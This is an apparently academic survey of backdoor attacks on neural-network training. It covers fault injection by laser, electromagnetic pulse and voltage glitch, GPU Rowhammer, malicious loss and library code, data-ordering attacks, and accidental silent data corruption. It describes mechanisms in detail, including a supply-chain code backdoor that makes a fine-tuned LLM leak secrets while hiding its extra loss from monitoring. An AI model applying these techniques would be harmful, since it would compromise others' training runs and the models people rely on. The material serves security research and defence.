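In DeepLaser, Breier and colleagues attacked an ATmega328P, the 8-bit chip on an Arduino Uno board. The chip executes one instruction at a time, each taking 62.5 nanoseconds. They opened the chip's package and aimed an infrared laser at the back of the silicon, where only about 0.04% of the area responded to the laser.

The network had 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The program raised the voltage on one of the chip's pins when an activation function started, so the researchers knew when to fire. They varied the delay between this signal and firing until they had targeted every instruction in the function.

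The compiled ReLU code copies a positive pre-activation to the output and then jumps over the instructions that clear the output. The laser made the chip skip this jump.

The result depends on how the compiler orders the code. If the clearing instructions came before the copying instructions, skipping the jump between them would let negative numbers through and leave positive ones unchanged.

Whether the required fault can be injected also depends on the activation function. With sigmoid, the laser made the chip skip a minus sign, which turned the output y into 1 − y. This value still varies with the image, so it wouldn't give the later layers the constant signal that a FooBaR-style attack needs.

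Breier and colleagues injected one fault per activation function, so the experiment shows that a laser can silence a single neuron. They only simulated attacks on larger networks. In those simulations, an attacker had to silence at least three quarters of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer to make the network wrong more than half the time.

### What researchers have faulted since

Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks, including DeepLaser. Twelve targeted microcontrollers, four targeted FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure) and one targeted a small Intel accelerator, the Neural Compute Stick 2. None targeted a GPU or a server processor. All 17 disturbed inference, 15 to cause wrong answers and two to steal the network's weights.

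Later experiments show that the effect is not limited to one 8-bit chip. In 2023, Gaine and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses and lasers to skip instructions on a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M4, including in its ReLU code. In a 2025 experiment on the Neural Compute Stick, 21% of the electromagnetic pulses succeeded.

### LATCH: a fault as the trigger

Hommes and colleagues' own attack, LATCH, reverses the order of FooBaR. The attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with the software or data, and a fault during inference activates it without any change to the image.

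To plant the backdoor, the training program overwrites one number in a feature map with a fixed high value for 10% of the training images and relabels those images as class 7. The network learns to output class 7 whenever that value appears in that position. After training, the researchers convert the network to 8-bit integers, where the trigger value is 127, the maximum. In a second version of the attack, they edit the trained weights directly and need no training data.

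This experiment is further evidence that a network can associate an artificial internal value with a label. Accuracy on ordinary MNIST images was 99.4%. However, as in the experiment by Salem and colleagues, the attacker changed the labels, which a pure fault attack can't do.

The researchers tested electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches on two different Cortex-M4 boards. The table shows how often an attempt caused the intended fault.

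| Dataset and target of the fault | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one input pixel | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| MNIST, first convolutional layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, second convolutional layer | 17.8% | 100% |
| MNIST, one multiplication instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, second convolutional layer | 5.8% | 100% |

Whenever the fault succeeded, the network gave the target answer on every test image. The voltage glitches were highly repeatable in the convolutional layers, but their advantage may come partly from the board running at 7.37 MHz instead of 32 MHz.

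Low success rates matter less at inference, because the attacker can keep trying. For the multiplication instruction, the first success came after a median of six attempts. During training, an example passes through the network once per epoch, and FooBaR needs faults in many neurons during that pass. If each attempt succeeded 34.3% of the time, an attacker aiming at 25 ReLUs would succeed on eight or nine on average, and on a different group each time. At a 99.9% success rate, all 25 faults would succeed for 97.5% of the examples. Failed attempts can also reset the chip, which would interrupt training.

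A result in LATCH makes the ReLU-skip fault more plausible. When a pulse hit the instruction that loads a pixel, it left zero in the register. If the chip had just skipped the instruction, the register would still have held the previous pixel. A fault of this kind could set a neuron's output to zero even if the ReLU code had no jump to skip.

Hommes and colleagues added signals to the program to mark when the target operation started and ended, which a real attacker might not be able to do. They acknowledge that finding the right moment to inject a fault would be harder without these signals.

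They also tested the backdoors against four detectors:

- Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that sends every image to the same class.
- STRIP blends a suspicious image with clean ones and checks whether the answer stays the same.
- Activation Clustering looks for separate groups among the activations that a set of images produces.
- ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether one of them pushes the network towards a particular class.

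| Location of the trigger | Detectors that found it, MNIST | Detectors that found it, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixel | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| First convolutional layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Second convolutional layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The detectors mostly check the input for a trigger, and LATCH doesn't add one. When the researchers had STRIP inject the fault itself, it detected the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected nearly every clean image. These results provide little evidence about FooBaR, because its attacker has to submit an altered image.

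### How many faults each training attack needs

The training attacks differ enormously in the number of faults they need.

| Attack | Effect of each fault | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FooBaR, 25 ReLUs | one ReLU outputs zero | 5,851 images × ½ × 25 | 73,000 per epoch |
| DeepBaR, VGG-19, last convolutional layer | one ReLU outputs zero | 1,300 images × 0.9 × 100,352 | 117 million in one epoch |
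| DeepBaR, DenseNet-121, final ReLU layer | one ReLU outputs zero | 1,300 images × 0.9 × 50,176 × 10 epochs | 587 million in ten epochs |
| Cai, Zhang and Yao, feature maps | one bit of an activation flips | 7,820 batches × 64 channels | 500,000 in ten epochs |
| DeepVenom | one bit of a weight flips | – | 11 to 49 in the whole run |

The FooBaR figure assumes that the target digit is 8. For other digits, it ranges from about 68,000 to 84,000. The 100,352 activations in VGG-19 come from a feature map of 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels.

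Some of the ReLUs counted in the FooBaR and DeepBaR totals, perhaps half, would have output zero anyway, but an attacker who can't tell which ones has to fault them all. The totals are also correct only if every attempt works. At a success rate of 20%, FooBaR would take about 365,000 attempts per epoch.

DeepVenom needs so few faults because changed weights persist, whereas the machine computes activations afresh for each image.

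### Could one fault clear a whole layer?

If one fault could silence an entire layer, FooBaR would need about 2,900 faults per epoch and DeepBaR 1,170. According to Hommes and colleagues, Gaine's team found that a single pulse can end a convolution loop early, so the chip doesn't compute the rest of the layer.

This would leave the missing activations at zero, as the attacker wants, if the program had cleared the output memory beforehand. If the memory still held activations from the previous image, the later layers would train on a mixture of two images. In a program that applies ReLU in a separate loop after the convolution, ending the ReLU loop early would leave negative numbers in place.

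A number that the whole layer shares might be a better target. The 8-bit networks in LATCH divide all of a layer's outputs by the same number, and a fault that made this number much larger would reduce every output to zero or close to it. Nobody seems to have tried this during training, which normally uses floating-point numbers anyway.

### A test on a microcontroller looks feasible

FooBaR's main network has 111,146 parameters, which take up about 445 KB as 32-bit numbers. The microcontroller that Hommes and colleagues attacked with electromagnetic pulses has 640 KB of working memory, so it could train this network if another computer sent it the images one at a time. An epoch would probably take an hour or more, so the researchers would need up to 20 successful faults a second.

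The pulse generator in LATCH could recover between successive ReLUs. It regains full strength in 0.8 microseconds, and the ReLUs would be at least 24 microseconds apart at 32 MHz because each first-layer neuron has 784 inputs. Such an experiment would show whether the backdoor survives missed faults, accidental damage to other values and occasional resets. FooBaR simulated none of these.

It would not show that the attack works on the machines that train larger networks. Those machines process images in batches, compute many values at once and usually run different ReLU code.

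### Shuffled batches

Training programs normally shuffle the examples before every epoch, so the attacker has to find out when the target class comes up. Breier and colleagues assume that FooBaR's attacker can see when it does. Finding the target class is harder in *DeepBaR*, which uses batches of 64 images. ImageNet has about 20,000 such batches, and about 6% of them contain an image of any given class. The attacker would have to identify both the right batch and the right image within it.

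However, the order may be predictable. A computer shuffles with a pseudo-random generator, and researchers often fix its starting value, the seed, so that others can reproduce their results. An attacker who knows the seed, the software and the dataset could work out the order in advance.

An attacker who can identify the batch but not separate its images might silence the layer for all 64 images in the batch. About one in 64 blank signals would have the target label, compared with one in 1,000 images overall. The network's best prediction for a blank signal would give the target class a probability of about 1.6% and every other class about 0.1%. The target class would still rank first, as it did in the DenseNet-121 experiment, but with very low confidence.

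### Parallel processors without a jump to skip

The DeepLaser fault relies on code that handles one neuron at a time and contains a jump. GPU code usually has neither property. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) explains that a GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. Skipping an instruction for one group would therefore affect up to 32 activations. This reduces the number of faults needed, but silencing VGG-19's last convolutional layer for one image would still take 3,136 faults, and DeepBaR's full attack would take about 3.7 million.

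The faults would also have to come very quickly. A modern GPU applies ReLU to this layer for a batch of 64 images in roughly 0.2 milliseconds, during which the generator in LATCH could fire about 250 pulses. Some generators fire much faster, but different parts of the chip process different groups at the same time, so the attacker would have to hit the right groups without disturbing the others.

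GPU compilers typically turn ReLU into a maximum or selection instruction, without a jump. If the processor skipped that instruction, the output register would keep its earlier contents. If those were the pre-activation, negative numbers would pass through and positive ones would be unaffected. Desktop and server processors have similar instructions that handle 8 or 16 numbers at once.

*DeepBaR* suggests clearing the output register instead of skipping the jump. LATCH provides some evidence that this is possible, since a pulse set a register to zero on a Cortex-M4. Clearing the register would work however the ReLU is coded, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it on a GPU.

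FooBaR and DeepBaR also mention methods that need no physical access, such as Plundervolt, CLKSCREW and VoltJockey. These use software to change a processor's voltage or clock frequency until it produces errors. They require privileged access to the machine, and an attacker with such access can normally change the training program directly.

The exception is training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The operator might still be able to disturb the processor, however. Researchers have used faults to steal cryptographic keys from such environments, so this may be the most realistic setting for a ReLU attack on a server, although no one seems to have published a test of it.

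### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Attacks on weights face fewer of these problems, but DeepVenom flipped bits in a computer's main memory. A separate graphics card keeps the weights it is using in its own memory, which a program that hammers main memory cannot reach. Since 2025, researchers have learned to flip bits in graphics card memory too. The figures below, which Lin and colleagues compiled in *GPUThor*, are for an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with ECC switched off.

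| Attack | Published | Flips per GB | Use of the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | 16 | ruining the accuracy of finished networks |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | taking over the computer |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | taking over the computer |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | taking over the computer |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | taking over the computer, even with ECC on |

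GPUHammer found only eight bit flips in the part of the memory it tested. A single flip in a 16-bit weight was still enough to reduce the accuracy of five image networks by 56% to 80%. The number of flips varies between cards. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

GPUThor produced so many more bit flips because it accesses the rows next to its target much more intensively. Memory chips detect heavily accessed rows and refresh their neighbours, so attackers also access decoy rows to divert this defence. Earlier attacks on GPUs accessed the decoys about as often as the rows next to the target.

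None of these attacks planted a backdoor during training, but GPUThor's flip rate makes a GPU version of DeepVenom more plausible. GPUs can manage memory in pages of 2 MB, each with about 16.8 million bit positions. An attacker who can influence which physical page holds a weight, but not the weight's position within the page, can make a useful flip only if some page on the card has a weak cell at exactly that position.

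At GPUThor's rate, the A6000's 48 GB would contain about 5.5 million weak cells. If they were spread evenly, about 28% of bit positions within a page would have a weak cell on at least one page, compared with 0.2% at GDDRHammer's rate. Each cell may flip in only one direction, which leaves fewer usable flips. But an attacker who can choose among millions of weights might still find the few dozen flips that DeepVenom needs.

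The attacker would also have to share the GPU with the victim. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar assume that customers take turns on one GPU, which some cloud providers allow. If a training run has the GPU to itself, no other customer can hammer its memory, although malicious code in the victim's own software still could. When customers take turns, hammering can only corrupt values that remain in memory after the victim's turn ends, which always include the weights but may not include many of the activations.

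### What ECC prevents

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). On these cards, ECC appears to protect each 16-byte block separately. It corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but it can treat three wrong bits as a single error and flip a fourth bit without reporting a fault.

The GPUThor paper describes flips with ECC switched on for only one card, the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack defeated ECC on four workstation cards. The other three were rented, and the cloud provider did not offer the option of switching ECC on. With ECC off, all four showed double flips that ECC could not have corrected, so the rented three are probably vulnerable too.

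Lin and colleagues hammered four banks (sections of the memory) on the A6000 for about a day each. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect. When ECC detects an error it can't correct, every program on the card stops within about 10 milliseconds, including any training run. A backdoor needs dozens of undetected changes at particular positions, so ECC makes a DeepVenom-style attack on such a card very difficult.

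An attacker needs far less to take over the computer, and then needs no further faults. Lin and colleagues took it over with the one silent error. They also showed that a detected error can be enough if the attacker changes the computer's main memory before the card stops.

According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, NVIDIA's notice of 21 August 2026 still recommends ECC. The notice also recommends the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a graphics card can access. In the experiments, the takeover that used a detected error worked only with the IOMMU off, but the one that used the silent error also worked with it on.

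### Memory in data-centre accelerators

These results all concern GDDR6 memory. GPUThor caused no flips on three other GDDR6 cards, the A10, L4 and L40, or on the RTX 4090, which uses the newer GDDR6X. Lin and colleagues suggest that these cards may have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack might overcome, or may not be vulnerable.

The accelerators that train most large networks, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the one HBM card it tested, an A30 with HBM2. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA found none on cards with HBM2e either.

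But HBM isn't immune to Rowhammer. According to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, earlier tests with specialised equipment flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 accesses to a row. The figure for DDR4, the main memory in one of DeepVenom's computers, was 10,000. This suggests that HBM2 cells are vulnerable, and that the defences around them or the difficulty of accessing rows fast enough protected the A30.

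Lin and colleagues did not produce any flips on an A100. They claim only that three flips in one block could go unnoticed there too, because the A100 has the same general type of ECC. The Next Web also passes on a report that makes a broader claim, that GPUThor's takeover could work on the A100. Newer HBM3 memory also corrects some errors inside the chip, which makes flips harder for an attacker to observe, and Lin and colleagues leave attacks on it to future work.

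## Software changes that corrupt training in the same way

Breier and colleagues acknowledge that software could also insert FooBaR's backdoor. FooBaR and DeepBaR simulated faults with software changes, so their results are direct evidence that a software attack works, but only indirect evidence that a physical one does.

An attacker could hide such code in several parts of a training program:

| Part | What altered code could do |
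|---|---|
| Activation function | return zero for chosen examples |
| Loss | add a second, hidden goal |
| Data loader | choose which genuine examples come up, and when |
| Optimiser | enlarge or replace some gradients |
| Numerical library | return wrong results for particular inputs |
| Compiler | add any of these changes while the source code stays clean |

A ReLU function normally receives only pre-activations, so code added to it couldn't select the images of 8s. The labels are available in the code that computes the loss. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) notes that the popular transformers library computes the loss in the same function that runs the network. A few extra lines in that function could reproduce FooBaR.

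### Changing the loss

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked the loss code itself. Their attacker alters this code before training starts and never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. For each batch, the altered code makes copies of some examples, adds a trigger to them and gives them the attacker's label. It then computes a second loss on these copies and combines it with the normal one:

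loss = α₀ × normal loss + α₁ × backdoor loss.

The stored dataset stays clean because the poisoned copies exist only in memory.

The attacker can't tune α₀ and α₁ in advance, so the code computes them during training. It uses the positive weights that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A small step against the combined gradient then reduces both losses by the same amount, so training doesn't favor one task over the other.

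| Task | Trigger | Normal accuracy, without and with the attack | Backdoor success, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, training from scratch | nine pixels | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning | one pixel | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Counting faces in photographs | one pixel | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Rating film reviews | the name "Ed Wood" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

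In the third task, the backdoor makes the network identify four particular people instead of counting faces. In the fourth, it makes the network rate any review that mentions the director Ed Wood as positive, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any input.

These results are stronger than DeepBaR's because the attacker doesn't need the finished weights, one small trigger works on almost any image, and the comparison with an uninfected network shows that the altered code caused nearly all of the attack's success on ImageNet.

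The attack slows training and uses more memory because the second loss needs its own passes through the network. Restricting the attack to a tenth of the batches, and to half the examples in each, greatly reduced this overhead. An owner would notice the remaining overhead only if they knew how long the run should take.

In 2020, the tests in three popular PyTorch repositories checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing the program's computational graph, the record of which operations produced the loss, with a signed copy at every step. This would expose the extra passes, but it would miss a hardware fault or a change inside the ReLU operation, because in both cases the graph would still list an ordinary ReLU.

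### Choosing the order of the data

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that changes only which examples the network sees at each step, leaving the examples and their labels unaltered. The attack code could be in the data loader, the operating system or the storage system.

The order of the batches matters because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. Suppose a single weight w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and two batches have the losses ½(w − 1)² and 2(w + 1)². Training on the first batch and then the second moves w to 0.1 and then to −0.34. In the opposite order, w moves to −0.4 and then to −0.26.

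Reordering whole batches reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to about 79%. Rearranging examples between batches, for instance by sorting them by difficulty, reduced it to about 30%. That was the highest accuracy in the run, reached in the first epoch while the attacker was still collecting data. On a news classification task, reordering whole batches made almost no difference.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker calculates the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would produce. The attacker then samples 300 batches of genuine images and supplies the one with the most similar gradient. The resulting update resembles one from poisoned images, although the network trains only on genuine ones.

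Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, with several batch sizes:

| Trigger | Attacker can read the model | Attacker uses a stand-in model |
|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern over the whole image | 69% to 91% | 49% to 68% |
| Nine white lines | 22% to 34% | 16% to 18% |

Normal training gave about 10%, and ordinary poisoning over 99%. The flag pattern works much better, probably because it obscures the image. Shumailov and colleagues say that their method controls what the model answers when it makes a mistake, so a trigger that causes few mistakes gives the attacker few answers to control.

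To plant the backdoor, the attacker has to repeat some examples and leave others out, and an owner who logs which examples the network receives could notice this. The reordering attacks that use every example exactly once only reduce accuracy.

### Compromised libraries

An attacker who controls a training library can change gradients directly. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for training and running networks. The victim might install it as a package that promises faster training. The extension runs with ordinary user privileges and can change gradients between the backward pass and the optimiser step.

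An accomplice puts one poisoned image into the public training data. The image carries a visible trigger and a faint noise pattern that only the extension recognises. When the extension detects the image, it removes the noise, repeats the image in the next 200 batches and multiplies the gradient by five.

With the extension, this single image produced success rates of 92% to 98% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the introduction's claim of over 97% on all three is too high. Without the extension, the rates were 0.1% to 3.2%. Rahaman and colleagues explain that one image is enough because the extension increases its influence a thousandfold, which they calculate is equivalent to poisoning 20% of the data. The correct figure is 2%, because one image in CIFAR-10's 50,000 is 0.002%, not 0.02%.

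Signing the package wouldn't help, because a signature identifies who published the code but doesn't verify how the code affects gradients. Data filters also failed to find the single poisoned image.

Software attacks have also targeted language models. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered the code that comes with a downloadable model. While the victim fine-tunes the model on private data, the altered code searches the data for passwords and similar secrets, and trains the model to repeat each one in response to a particular query. The attacker can send these queries once the model is online.

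The code hides this extra training from the loss curve by returning

loss = normal loss + (hidden loss − copy of hidden loss),

where the program treats the copy as a constant. If the normal loss is 2 and the hidden loss is 5, the program reports 2 + 5 − 5 = 2. The backward pass ignores constants, so the hidden loss still contributes its full gradient.

In a Llama model with three billion parameters, the attack recovered 98.4% to 100% of the secrets the researchers had planted in the data. Scores on the normal task fell by at most 3%, and training took 13.8% longer. None of the four code scanners or 30 reviews by AI models detected the attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone tracing the data through the code might find it, and that unusually large updates in some layers could also reveal it.

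### Compilers and accidental bugs

A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor. A malicious compiler could insert the ReLU change into those instructions while leaving the source code clean. No published experiment seems to have done this to a training run. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes ImpNet, an attack in which a compromised compiler adds to a model a hidden branch that no check of the source code reveals.

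The compiler may not have to be malicious. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, prepared models whose backdoors do nothing until an official, unmodified compiler processes them. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. In both cases, the attacker prepares the model before compilation and does not target training.

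Accidental bugs show that wrong calculations can go unnoticed in widely used training software. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for checking training that runs on many processors, detected 11 known silent bugs in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine libraries. It also found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. Some operations received outdated inputs, and others received inputs at the wrong scale.

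*torchtest2* (2026) examines 18 silent errors that the developers of another checking tool, TrainCheck, collected. A test of the model alone could have found only three. The others included data lost in transfers between GPUs, compiler bugs, badly seeded data loaders and a training loop that never cleared old gradients.

These reports suggest that a deliberate change could go undetected for some time in the same places, and that its author could plausibly call it a mistake, though none of them describes a bug that planted a backdoor. General-purpose tests are hard to write because the correct result depends on the operation, its inputs and the context (*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, 2026).

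### How the two routes compare

| | Altered software | Hardware fault |
|---|---|---|
| Access | a way to get code into the victim's program, possibly months earlier | the device itself, or a process that shares its hardware, during training |
| Precision | any value the code can reach, for any example | often poor, and dependent on the device |
| Persistence | affects every run until someone removes the code | affects only the attacked run |
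| Traces | altered source code or program files, and often extra running time | no altered files, but possibly crashes or memory errors |
| Repeated run | reproduces the error | normally does not |

Software can alter weights much more precisely than hardware fault injection can. A program can change any weight it has access to, while Tol, Islam and colleagues could flip only 0.036% of the memory cells they tested in *An Optimization Perspective on Realizing Backdoor Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

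Remote faults can leave evidence when the memory has ECC, which can report errors or stop the program, although Breier and colleagues write that such faults leave no trace in security logs. An attacker who uses malicious software instead can delete the package after training, but the victim may still have a record of installing it.

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor planted by a fault attack if the attacker doesn't return, but altered code persists and would plant the backdoor again.

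### A bug that two machines agree on

Suppose a library contains a bug that makes a ReLU return zero for some images of the digit 8. The owner trains the same network on two machines of the same type, with the same starting weights, data order and random seeds, and compares the weights after each step.

The table uses the two weights from the earlier example of a single training step, in which one activation was wrongly zero.

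| Cause of the zero | Weights on machine A | Weights on machine B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the shared code | 0.500 and 0.538 | 0.500 and 0.538 | no difference |
| Brief hardware fault on machine A | 0.500 and 0.538 | 0.536 and 0.518 | difference after one step |

Adding more machines wouldn't help, because each would run the same buggy code. An auditor who replayed the training with the same library would also get matching weights. To find the bug, the owner needs a result from code that doesn't share the bug, such as a simple, independently written ReLU.

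The test also needs inputs that trigger the bug. Checking that ReLU(2) equals 2 won't reveal a bug that appears only when the label is 8. If the bug affects a random half of the 8s, a test with ten 8s would miss it about once in 1,000 times. A bug that chose its examples at random would also show up in the two-machine comparison if its random numbers differed between the machines, so a careful attacker would choose them by a fixed rule based on the image.

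The comparison can also raise false alarms if the machines differ. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that different types of processors give slightly different results for the same model, and that an attacker can build a backdoor that depends on these differences. The owner would have to use matching hardware or allow small discrepancies, but allowing them might hide a small fault.

### Do software attacks make hardware faults irrelevant?

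Software is the better option for most attackers. They can spread a malicious package without going near a victim's machine, and the same code can infect many victims.

But some attackers can reach the hardware and not the software. Tol and colleagues consider an attacker who is another customer on the same cloud server, with ordinary user privileges and no influence over the victim's software. Someone who has a device that runs only signed code may be able to glitch its power supply but not install a modified library. A server's operator is in a similar position if training runs in a protected part of the processor.

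The cloud customer could attempt a DeepVenom-style attack on the weights, but FooBaR and DeepBaR need far more control over the machine. An attacker with that much control can normally change the software instead, so these two attacks make sense mainly on locked devices and in protected processors.

An attacker who can both inject faults and alter software might choose the method that the victim's checks are less likely to catch. That would be faults if the victim inspects all the code but trains only once, or altered software if the victim trains twice but never reads the libraries.

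An attacker could also combine the two routes. Someone who controls only the data order could put many images of the target class into the same batch. A fault that silenced a layer for the whole batch would then affect mostly the intended images, which would remove one of the main obstacles to DeepBaR. No one seems to have tested this combination.

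## Accidental hardware faults in real training runs

Hardware faults can also corrupt values during training without an attacker. Some chips have manufacturing defects that testing missed, others wear out, and many of the resulting errors trigger no warning. Nobody seems to have published a deliberate fault attack on a large training run, so these accidents are the best evidence of how corrupted values affect training at that scale.

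### How often it happens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days and attributes six of them (1.4%), an average of one every nine days, to silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar estimate from *Gemini* (2023) of one event every week or two while Google trained its first Gemini models.

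Meta's figure works out to roughly one event per 400 years of GPU time, or one about every 50 years on average for a machine with eight GPUs. But a few defective chips cause most of the errors, so most owners would never see one, while the owner of a bad chip might see them repeatedly.

These counts include only the corruption that someone noticed. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a rate per training step. During that run, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums from each device. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. The true rate could be higher, since the system didn't repeat steps whose metrics looked normal.

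A defect can also go unnoticed through several runs. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a machine whose faulty arithmetic became apparent when the gradient norm peaked at around a million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, which Poolside attributes to smaller activations in those runs.

### What faulty hardware gets wrong

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. Some had been healthy until customers used them for training. The researchers trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one at the same time. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation, so healthy machines produced identical results and any difference had to come from a hardware fault.

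To measure the errors, Ma and colleagues compared the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, the two main kinds of layer in a language model, with the correct outputs. They replaced each faulty output with the correct one before the next layer used it, so errors couldn't accumulate. Twelve of the 15 machines produced errors in this test. In the forward pass of the attention layers, an average of 2.9% of values were wrong on the worst machine, compared with about one in 15 billion on another. The errors often came in bursts. In one machine's worst step, the average error was 1,120 times the size of the correct value.

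More frequent checks also made errors rarer. One machine made hardly any errors while the researchers compared every layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. Ma and colleagues think this happened because the extra checks left the chips less busy. A machine could therefore pass a slow, careful test and still make errors in normal use.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, studied the errors by simulating defects in individual logic gates. Their model of a data-centre GPU had two of the chip's many processing units. They fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs and compared the output with a fault-free run. The simulations took more than three million hours of computing and produced about 600 million wrong values:

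| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or NaN (the marker for an undefined result) | 1.0% |

Defects in GPU control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of a processing unit's output, mostly with zeros. The FooBaR and DeepBaR attacks depend on forcing activations to zero. These results suggest that a single GPU fault could do this to many activations at once.

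But the table counts wrong values rather than faults, so a few defects that wiped out large areas could account for much of the 50.7%. Tung and colleagues also explain that the output memory started at zero and that control faults often stopped the program from writing to it. During training, that memory may still hold earlier results, in which case the next layer would receive those instead of the zeros that the ReLU attack requires.

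### Which errors fade

Most accidental errors seem to do little lasting harm. In their experiments, Altenbernd and colleagues altered inputs to matrix multiplications on one GPU while it trained small Llama-type language models. The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The effect on the final loss depended on which bit they flipped:

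| Bit flipped | Change in the number | Effect on the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mantissa or sign | at most half its value, or opposite sign | none measurable |
| Three lowest exponent bits | 2, 4 or 16 times larger or smaller | none measurable |
| Next two exponent bits | 256 or 65,536 times larger or smaller | higher loss |
| Three highest exponent bits | at least four billion times larger or smaller | NaN |

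Tung and colleagues found that accidental faults flip exponent bits less often than mantissa bits, which may explain why so many errors are harmless.

DeepVenom also flips only the three lowest exponent bits, but it does so in stored weights, where the change persists.

The frequency of the faults matters as well. Altenbernd and colleagues repeatedly flipped a sensitive bit in the backward pass of a model with 60 million parameters and measured the loss after 1,000 steps:

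| Steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about permanent defects, which can corrupt a run for weeks. They simulated defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100, collected more than 6,000 of the resulting error patterns and replayed them during training on one of the 16 GPUs in each run. They trained two sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, from scratch in 7,664 complete runs.

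Faults in up to 1% of training steps had no detectable effect on the finished model. Faults in 5% or more of steps damaged it, and those that began early in training did more harm than later ones. Google's rate of 0.015% is far below these levels, but a defective chip may fail much more often than the run's average until someone removes it.

The two studies disagree about faults in the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found that the effects of these faults mostly faded at once, and that faults in the backward pass caused the damage. Tyagi and colleagues found that forward faults were among the most harmful, along with errors in the gradients that one layer passes back to the previous one. Errors in the weight gradients were largely harmless.

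The number of GPUs probably explains part of this. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, but with 16 GPUs, averaging divides an error in one GPU's weight gradients by 16. Averaging also dilutes a forward error's effects, but by then the error may have spread to the gradients of many layers. The forward faults in *LLM-PRISM* may also have been larger, because the replayed patterns could corrupt whole blocks or rows of values.

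### Which errors cause loss spikes

Large errors in the backward pass are the clearest cause of loss spikes. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, the gradient norm was normally about 2, but some faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹.

Most of these runs survived because of gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, clipping shrinks a faulty gradient with a norm of 200 by a factor of 200. The correct values in the gradient shrink by the same factor, so the network learns very little from that step. The loss still rose in bumps after such faults.

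Without gradient clipping, one fault could permanently stop training. Adam's running average of squared gradients became infinite, and dividing by it reduced every later update of the affected weights to zero. Clipping scales every gradient to zero when the gradient norm is infinite, so in a large run, one faulty GPU could waste the work that thousands of others did in that step.

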